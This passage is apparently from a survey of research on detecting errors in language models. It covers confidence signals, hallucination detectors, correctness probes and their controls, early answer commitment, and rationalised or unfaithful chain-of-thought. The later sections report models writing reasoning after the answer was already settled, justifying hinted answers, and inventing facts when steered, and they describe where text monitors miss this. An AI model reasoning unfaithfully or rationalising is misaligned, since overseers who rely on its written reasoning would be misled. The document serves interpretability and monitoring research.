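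They then calculated the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal states on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct. Adding this difference made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. But the researchers defined confidence as the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the difference could partly represent abstaining itself, which weakens the result.

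Kumaran and colleagues asked the models in a separate step how sure they were. The replies helped predict abstention even after accounting for the output probabilities, but they were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 that was almost unrelated to the model's representation of correctness. Pushing the model towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. Models therefore seem to use some internal form of confidence to decide whether to answer, but answering is not a reliable sign that they know the answer.

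### Combining likelihood, entropy and internal states

If each signal misses different errors, a detector that combines them should do better. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines three signals from a single answer. The first two are the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote and the token entropy, each averaged over the answer. The third is the sequence of internal states at a middle layer, which a small neural network scans for local patterns. The detector weights the three signals differently for each answer and produces a risk score. The researchers trained it on labels from a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer.

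On 284 answers that people had marked, the combination clearly beat the separate measures of uncertainty.

| Method | Additional sampled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0 | 0.598 |
| Token entropy | 0 | 0.737 |
| Semantic entropy | 9 | 0.757 |
| Logistic regression on HaluNet's signals | 0 | 0.835 |
| HaluNet | 0 | 0.874 |

Most of the gain came from the signals rather than HaluNet's design, since plain logistic regression achieved much of it. Internal states contributed the most. Versions that included them consistently beat versions with only likelihood and entropy, and adding likelihood or entropy to the internal states often helped a little more. HaluNet was also faster than semantic entropy, taking about 98 seconds to produce and check 100 answers from Llama 3 8B, compared with about 770.

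Among the 20% of answers that HaluNet rated riskiest, 96.5% were wrong, but nearly half of all the answers in this test were wrong. When Qwen3 14B answered questions about a passage it had been given, only 8.6% of its answers were wrong, as were about 25% of the riskiest fifth. A perfect detector would have reached 43% in that fifth. Sampling sometimes did better than HaluNet. On the same dataset without the passages, a method that checks sampled answers for contradictions scored 0.825, compared with 0.755 for HaluNet.

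Like CRV, HaluNet learned from labels that marked answers as correct or incorrect, so it doesn't detect guessing. Internal states also reflect how familiar a subject is, which may account for part of their advantage.

Pawar and colleagues tested combinations that use only sampled answers and token probabilities, because companies usually don't give outsiders access to internal states. A trained classifier that used both signals performed best in nearly half of their comparisons across models and datasets. But on GPT-5.4, it alone performed best on only one of seven datasets, while a simple score based on token probabilities did best on three. Most of the datasets had 200 questions or fewer, and on every dataset the top method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one competitor.

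## Probes that predict whether an answer is right

A correctness probe predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. It is the simplest of the detectors that, like HaluNet, learn from answers marked right or wrong. If a probe can predict a wrong answer to a sum before the model writes it, the model may seem to have worked out the right answer internally.

According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that language models can estimate how likely their answers are to be correct, and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on internal activity to detect false statements. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) applied such classifiers to addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, 800 sums of three-digit numbers, such as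 327 + 471, and recorded its internal activity at the equals sign, just before it wrote the first digit of the answer. They chose the sums so that the model got this digit wrong about half the time.

One probe predicted the digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers, even though the two digits often differed. Most of the error detectors built on such probes, for instance by flagging a sum when the two predictions disagreed, were also right more than 90% of the time. A probe that treated digits as points on a line failed, but one that treated them as points on a circle did about as well as more flexible probes:

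predicted digit = 10 · θ / 2π

Here θ is the angle of the point (w₁ · h, w₂ · h), whose coordinates are weighted sums of the activations. Probes trained on standalone addition problems also flagged wrong additions in written solutions to word problems, with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers had the model redo the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and kept all the right ones correct.

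It is tempting to conclude that Gemma had worked out the right digit and then written a different one. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The probe predicts correctness on items that are really new.
2. The visible text doesn't already reveal whether the answer is right.
3. The model uses the information that the probe finds.
4. The information arose from doing the task.

### Items that only look new

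Hidden overlap between the training and test sets can inflate a probe's score. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes how this happened in an earlier paper by the same author. Each source item produced several examples, and a random split put examples from the same item in both sets. Splitting by question removes this overlap.

The labels can also reflect something other than whether an answer is right. Kirin first allowed a model 224 tokens to solve each GSM8K problem and marked 61% of its answers correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the earlier "errors" were answers cut off at the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would partly have learned to predict length.

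Random labels can expose a flexible probe that memorises its way to a good score. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this control for probes that predict grammatical properties such as whether a word is a noun. As *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains, the control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

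selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective than flexible probes that identified parts of speech about as accurately. But a model's states can also help a probe score well on random labels. A state that identifies the word, for example, makes the word's label much easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that states give no such help. It tested a method that scored 74% on a control task with random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested the method was highly selective.

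A correctness probe needs a control for any shortcut it could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers studied beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5 7B, so position doesn't explain their success.

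### What the text already reveals

A probe that predicts errors on new items may only be detecting flaws that a reader could see in the text. Villuri and colleagues had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments, and probes on the models' internal states seemed to predict which conclusions were right. They then trained a classifier on ten features of the visible answers, such as length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new arguments, compared with 0.82 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to see.

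Even before the model began its answer, four features of the question, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe did. Poor labels had partly hidden the features' advantage. When the researchers labelled answers by matching keywords, the ten features and the probes scored about the same (0.87 and 0.86), because those labels depended on how an answer looked.

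Other studies find that internal states predict correctness better than text features do, though the advantage varies. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.81 for its probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for eleven features of the written reasoning, and combining the two helped. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-Math-7B before it wrote anything. On GSM8K, the probe scored 0.78 and a classifier that counted the words in the question scored 0.54. On AIME, a set of harder competition problems, the probe scored 0.75 and the word-count classifier 0.74, and the word-count classifier scored higher when the model's answer was the majority of five attempts.

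How well a probe works also depends on what it predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), using internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. It improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7 points. Refusal, unlike correctness, is determined by the model itself, so it has to be present in the model's late states.

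*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes reporting a probe's score relative to a floor, which comes from the input text without any language model, and a ceiling, which estimates the best achievable score:

share of headroom = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores here are R², the share of variation that a prediction explains. The floor is the share explained by the text alone. A probe that scores 0.6 has captured 14% of the gap between floor and ceiling if they are 0.55 and 0.9, but 91% if they are 0.1 and 0.65.

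### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues used questions with one-word answers so that the wording of an answer would not reveal whether it was right. They showed a model some premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 candidate conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation or two swapped names.

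Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its middle layers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on arguments whose logical structure was missing from the probe's training set. The probe still scored 0.90 when the false conclusion used nearly the same words as the true one.

Villuri and colleagues also checked the logit margin of YES over NO. With no probe or training, this margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model's output scores therefore reflected validity, although its answers may look as if it knows the answer and doesn't say it. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and the margin was above zero for all 1,200 items, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. It was larger for valid conclusions, but never low enough for the model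 to answer NO to invalid ones.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of the same failure. A model always gives answer A a logit of 0, and gives answer B a logit of −1 when B is right and −2 when it isn't, so it always chooses A. A probe on the model's internal state could correct all its errors, but B's logit is enough to make the same corrections.

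Villuri and colleagues call the 0.6B model's knowledge "mis-thresholded", not hidden, and their results support this. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on argument structures they had not used to choose the new threshold. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, bringing the average margin almost exactly to zero and largely preserving the order of the items. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

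| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, written freely | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| Correct answers, choosing only between YES and NO | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

By 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage had almost disappeared. The largest model did worse than the middle one when it wrote freely, but only because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. The small remaining advantage seems real. On the 82 items the 4B model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

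*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes with confidence estimates based on the model's output. The probes initially matched or beat the output-based estimates, but after a simple recalibration the output-based estimates generally had lower calibration error.

Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, meaning it ranked the items almost perfectly backwards. The model apparently had the right verdict but attached it to the wrong letter.

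### Information that the model does not use

The margin shows that the verdict reached the model's output scores, which is at least a form of use. Most probes come with no such evidence. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the gap between finding information and showing that a model uses it. They trained small transformers to report one digit of a number *N* in base *B*, at position *D*:

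digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. For the tens digit of 345, *N* is 345, *B* is 10 and *D* is 1. Dividing 345 by 10 gives 34.5, which rounds down to 34, and dividing 34 by 10 leaves a remainder of 4. The transformers got 99.8% of digits right for pairs of *N* and *B* that were not in their training data.

Linear probes recovered every step of the formula. At the position of *D* in the prompt, they predicted *B^D* almost perfectly (R² = 1.00) and the quotient *N / B^D* nearly as well (0.96). The model appeared to calculate the quotient there and pass it on to the answer.

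To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the answer positions received from *D*'s position with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the quotient travelled along this route, changing any of the three numbers should have changed the answer. When the other prompt differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the answer never changed. When it differed only in *D*, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time, so the route carried the digit position rather than the quotient.

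A wider search for the parts of the model that matter found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D* that joined late, near the answer. The answers may still count as computed, because they change with all three numbers in cases the model had never seen. But the probes would have misled researchers about how the model produced those answers.

Truth probes can fail in the same way. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In this persona, the models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the truth probes also shifted towards "true". But removing the probes' directions from the models' states reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the answer position had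 scores that correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

These removals are weaker evidence than the swaps in the digit task, because a model may hold the same information in more than one direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether the model needs the information. Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that they can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

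### Information that did not come from doing the task

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. A probe on this untrained network still predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive.

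A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its states still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can learn to predict sentiment from those states. The same could happen with correctness. If questions with long numbers tend to produce errors, a probe could predict the trained model's errors from the states of an untrained network that can't do arithmetic. The proposed safeguard is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and count only the difference between the two results. For probes, this removes some false discoveries and makes many other effects much smaller.

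Darade and Thorat found that probes could recover the quotient fairly well before the transformers had any training. Training closed at most 33% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for the quotient, compared with 98% for *B^D*. Probes could therefore get much of the apparent calculation from the way an untrained network mixes its inputs.

Sun and colleagues also considered whether their probe was adding the operands itself, since Gemma's state contains them. At layer 5, probes recovered the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not yet recover the answer. If the probe were doing the addition, it should have recovered the answer there too. This is fairly good evidence that it was not, although later layers might hold the operands in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues think the probe probably refines partial, noisy information about the result. In contrast,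 *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) found that the signal from one of its own arithmetic probes did not persist into a later layer, which suggested that the probe was partly solving the task.

In the YES/NO experiment, some of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, making it impossible to tell whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.82. Its score fell to 0.59 for conclusions with swapped roles, which stay grammatical and use the same words, while a probe on the full prompt scored 0.92. Most of the signal for those items must have come from relating the conclusion to the premises.

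A second task removed plausibility altogether. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model has to say whether it ends at a given position. Every false position was the true end of some other path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is true. A probe given only the position scored 0.50.

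| Path | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On the longer paths, which the model apparently couldn't track without writing anything down, the probe found almost nothing, even with 1,600 training examples. A probe that could compute the ant's position from the instructions should have done better.

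This is close to a test of whether the model did a calculation, because beating chance requires relating the position to the moves. But it doesn't require the full calculation. A model could reject many false positions by tracking only whether the ant had gone mostly left or mostly right, and a score of 0.70 may reflect no more than that. On the short paths the probe also had a clear advantage over the margin (0.118), so the model's internal state held information that was mostly missing from the output scores.

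### Predicting success early in the reasoning

Kirin looked for internal signs that Ouro-RLTT would answer small logic puzzles correctly. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token, and each run produces another set of internal states to measure. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and an automatic check excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. This mattered because in an earlier test, 56% of the answers had given the correct conclusion before the probe's cutoff.

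The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in the tokens it had written scored only 0.515. But a probe could do this by recognising hard questions, without detecting how the model works on them. On 1,164 new questions, the probe scored 0.683, and token confidence combined with simple facts such as the length of the proof scored 0.681. Combining all of these scored 0.734, but the margin of error for this gain just included zero.

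Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. When one was right and the other wrong, the probe gave the right one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. Ranking the answers by confidence and the facts about the question favored the right one in 52%. The model's internal states therefore contained some information about how a particular attempt was going.

A classifier that only counted words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%. Kirin also found that wrong answers usually reached their conclusion sooner than right ones. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of pairs where the wrong answer concluded sooner and in 52% of the other pairs, so it may mostly have detected a model moving quickly to a conclusion. On GSM8K, where the speed of reaching a conclusion was much less informative, the probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs, which is compatible with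 chance.

Kirin also trained probes to rank finished answers by quality. At one early layer, the top-ranked answer was among the best in 40% of cases after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third. Chance was 28%, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, and Kirin couldn't find out why. The 40% score is therefore only weak evidence that the probes detected quality after the first loop. Such probes also worked on a model without loops.

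Refusing to answer in the 30% of cases that the probe rated least likely to be right raised accuracy on the rest by 4 percentage points. Every attempt to use the probe's signal to improve the model's answers failed, and nothing in the study shows that the model itself uses the signal.

### How training changes the way a model reads its own states

A threshold that is too low makes a model say YES too often, but it can't make the model favour YES more strongly for false statements than for true ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses a measure from psychology to separate these failures. Suppose a model judges whether texts are by an AI, and its margin between "AI" and "human" counts as its evidence:

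d′ = (average margin on AI texts − average margin on human texts) / standard deviation

Adding the same amount to every margin leaves d′ unchanged, so a bias towards one answer doesn't affect it. A d′ of zero means the model doesn't distinguish the texts, and a negative d′ means it orders them backwards.

Laubrock tested six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In both versions, probes were good at separating German texts written by people from those written by AI. The models' own answers were not, and their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was often negative, which means they tended to get the labels backwards. Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34. The probes' success shows that the models had usable information that was missing from their answers or reversed in them. It doesn't show that the models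 had worked out who wrote each text, because classifiers that counted short sequences of words also separated the texts.

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements containing a negation, such as a claim that a city is not in a certain country. Probes could tell almost perfectly whether these statements were true in every model, but several models answered poorly until post-training improved their answers. When Laubrock copied internal states between versions of the same model, the states after the statement carried the improvement from the middle layers onwards. The statement's own states contributed in earlier layers, strongly in one of the four models traced. Training had mostly changed how the models turned what they represented into an answer.

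Adding just 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data improved its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages.

Post-training doesn't explain the 0.6B model's bias toward answering YES. Villuri and colleagues found the same bias in the version without post-training, where margins averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4B model without post-training had almost no bias.

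### When a probe adds something

Results from two commercial models in Laubrock's pilot study show when output scores are enough. Both models labelled at most 16% of AI-written chat messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still put the messages in roughly the right order, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a better threshold would have made its labels much more accurate. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.34, which means they tended to order the messages backwards. No threshold could have fixed that, but someone with labelled examples could have noticed the problem and reversed the scores.

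Villuri and colleagues are therefore right about short answers when the output scores are available and rank the cases correctly, and about long answers whose faults show in the text. A probe is more useful when the output scores reflect little of what the model has partly worked out, as on the short grid paths, or when users need a warning before the model answers. In the second case, the probe has to beat a simple estimate of the question's difficulty. The comparison between probes and margins covers synthetic tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the gap stays small in much larger models.

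Researchers could adapt the grid task to arithmetic to test whether a model calculated an answer, as well as whether the answer was right. They could ask whether 412 × 389 is 160,268, and take the false candidates from other problems whose products begin and end with the same digits. Rounding or checking the last digit would then not distinguish the true product from the false ones, so a probe could beat chance only if the model's states contained information about the middle digits.

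## When the answer is settled before the written reasoning

If a probe can predict a model's final answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may have played no part in producing that answer. Suppose a user asks which of four options explains the term "New World Order". The model recalls that the answer is B as soon as it has read the question, but then improvises several paragraphs weighing up all four options before giving it.

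A model has committed to an answer when its final answer can be read from its internal activity and no longer changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats whether the answer is readable and whether it has stopped changing as separate questions. A model stopped partway through its reasoning may give the right answer but give a different one if stopped later, in which case the early answer was only a first guess.

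Commitment is the point at which the answer becomes fixed, whether the model recalled it, computed it silently or guessed it. Steps written after that point look like a derivation, but the answer doesn't depend on them. Checking the facts won't reveal this, because the answer can be correct and every sentence accurate. Parekh and Goyal (2026) make a similar distinction in *Drop the Act*, noting that a valid proof can contain a long passage written after the answer was available.

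### Reasoning theater

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two multiple-choice tests to look for early commitment in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that often take several steps.

The researchers cut each piece of reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from what came before. One method was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines the internal states accordingly:

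pooled state = sum over tokens so far (weight of token × state at token)

A classifier then predicted A, B, C or D from the pooled state. A second method, forced answering, cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately. For comparison, a text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the reasoning so far and inferred which answer the model was heading for. It was instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

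On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning:

gap = average of | rise in probe accuracy − rise in monitor accuracy |

They calculated the same gap for forced answering.

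| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose at the same rate, even if one was always higher. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The measure is therefore most useful alongside the accuracy curves, which support the same contrast between the tests. That contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS than for R1, so question difficulty isn't the only influence.

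On the "New World Order" question, which comes from this study, the probe gave B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python 3, the probe was at one point about 90% confident in an answer that fitted Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed, so high probe confidence does not prove that the model had settled on an answer.

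Simple linear probes failed at this task. On MMLU, a linear probe that used the state at one token predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time. The attention probe predicted it 88% of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model's answer isn't readable at every token. The random-label result makes it unlikely that the attention probe simply memorised its training examples. The probe could still be combining evidence that the model hadn't combined yet, but this is less likely because forced answers were also accurate at the start.

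The probes carried over to GPQA-Diamond without further training, reaching 68% accuracy for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, where chance is 25%. Training them further on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference. The probes couldn't be perfectly accurate if the models hadn't yet settled on an answer early in their reasoning.

Smaller models seem to settle later. In versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the best probes averaged 55% to 73% on MMLU. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits with smaller models having stored fewer of the answers.

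A probe can also be used to stop the reasoning early, once it is confident of the answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 differ somewhat. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases, the probe's answers kept 97% of the model's original accuracy.

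### Backtracking and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", which would be misleading if the answer were already fixed. Boppana and colleagues used the text monitor to mark these changes of direction in R1's MMLU reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with rates of 0.053 and 0.096.

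According to the study's summary, changes of direction occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the measured difference is only about a factor of two. The timing is also unclear. In R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were twice as common soon after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied with the length of the window. Backtracking is therefore weak evidence that a model is changing its mind at that moment.

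### Where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on maths, logic and science questions. After each sentence, they ended the reasoning, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

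boundary = the sentence *i* that maximises (confidence after *i* − confidence before *i*)

Every response has a largest increase in confidence, but in gpt-oss-20b's answers to MATH-500 it was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that the answer usually appears suddenly. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In all the responses studied, confidence then stayed above the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its final level.

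To test whether the later text matters, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

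This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning when only the later numbers were wrong. In the other condition, the researchers removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. The later text also had some effect on the answers, since heavy changes to it altered 28% of them.

Boppana and colleagues found that early commitment depends on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that model family matters more. Part of the disagreement may come from how they chose their examples. Scalena and colleagues dropped responses where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence only a little. This removes many of the easy questions behind the MMLU result. The remaining responses mostly contain reasoning that helped at first and then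 continued after the answer had settled.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models on seven tests. At the end of each reasoning step, they decoded the model's internal state as if it were the final layer. They checked whether this gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the written text had stated that answer yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the recorded mismatches, the internal reading barely changed while the model continued to write.

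Li and colleagues also cut the reasoning at such steps and forced the model to answer, and its accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at random steps. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy. This is good evidence that the model often didn't need them.

The 61.9% figure is harder to interpret because the method tracks the correct answer, not the one the model will give. If a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and then writes pages justifying it, the correct answer may never appear in either its internal reading or its text, and every step would count as agreement. Low agreement doesn't show that the reasoning was useless, since written reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42), although one planning test accounts for much of this.

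### Answers that precede all reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They used a linear probe at the last token before the reasoning began to predict the model's eventual answer. The probe's AUROC was about 0.99 or higher on historical anachronisms and social judgments and 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

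Logical deduction was also the task on which written reasoning helped the models most. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90% but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. The probe therefore worked best where the model could answer without written reasoning, as expected if the probe detects an answer the model already has.

The researchers then replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning had a larger effect, changing more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. An answer can be available before the written reasoning and still change in response to it.

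Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' internal states along the probe's direction while the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes a model invented facts to support the new answer. In one case, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and accepted a sentence about him that it had previously rejected. At other times, a model stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

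The invented facts suggest that the direction affects the reasoning as well as the final answer. But the researchers pushed along the direction at every token, including the answer, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from changing an answer that was settled before the reasoning. In a separate test on one reasoning model, pushing along the probe's direction rarely changed the answer.

### Detecting rationalisation

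A model rationalises when it writes reasons for an answer it chose on other grounds, as Haiku did when it worked backwards from a suggested answer to a cosine problem. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether probes can detect this in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct.

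They sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the hint | Matches the hint | Motivated |
| Differs from the hint | Same as before | Resistant |
| Matches the hint | Matches the hint | Aligned |

Motivated and aligned responses are the hardest to tell apart, since both end with the suggested answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. Before any reasoning, their probe separated the two types about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full text. After the reasoning, the probe did better than GPT-5 nano. With resistant responses also included, the probe's AUROC before any reasoning was 0.65 to 0.82.

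GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might do better from the text alone. The labels also describe what would have happened without the hint, not how the model wrote its reasoning. A probe could predict them by detecting that the hint conflicts with the model's own preference, or that the model has no strong preference. Detecting either would be useful for a warning, but would not be direct evidence of rationalisation.

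In a related test on Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the option suggested by a hint with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, a monitor that checks only the middle of the reasoning could miss the hint's influence.

### Unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use

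Models also rationalise without a planted hint. In a study described by Cox and colleagues, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models were systematically biased towards yes or no and then justified those answers in their reasoning. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong at least once. Random mistakes could produce some contradictions, but a consistent bias suggests that something other than the stated comparison influenced the answers.

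In an example from *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car must be there. In 210 attempts with various prompts, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Longer reasoning helped only slightly. One response discussed walking speed, the weather and effort, briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, and then recommended walking without settling where the car was.

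Jo used an activation oracle to look for the answer just before the model gave its recommendation. The oracle returned "walk" in 10 of the 16 cases (63%) where the model recommended walking, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. It also returned "walk" in five of the six cases where the model recommended driving. These samples are small, but they suggest that the model's first guess was walking and that it occasionally corrected this to driving.

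### First guesses and real checks

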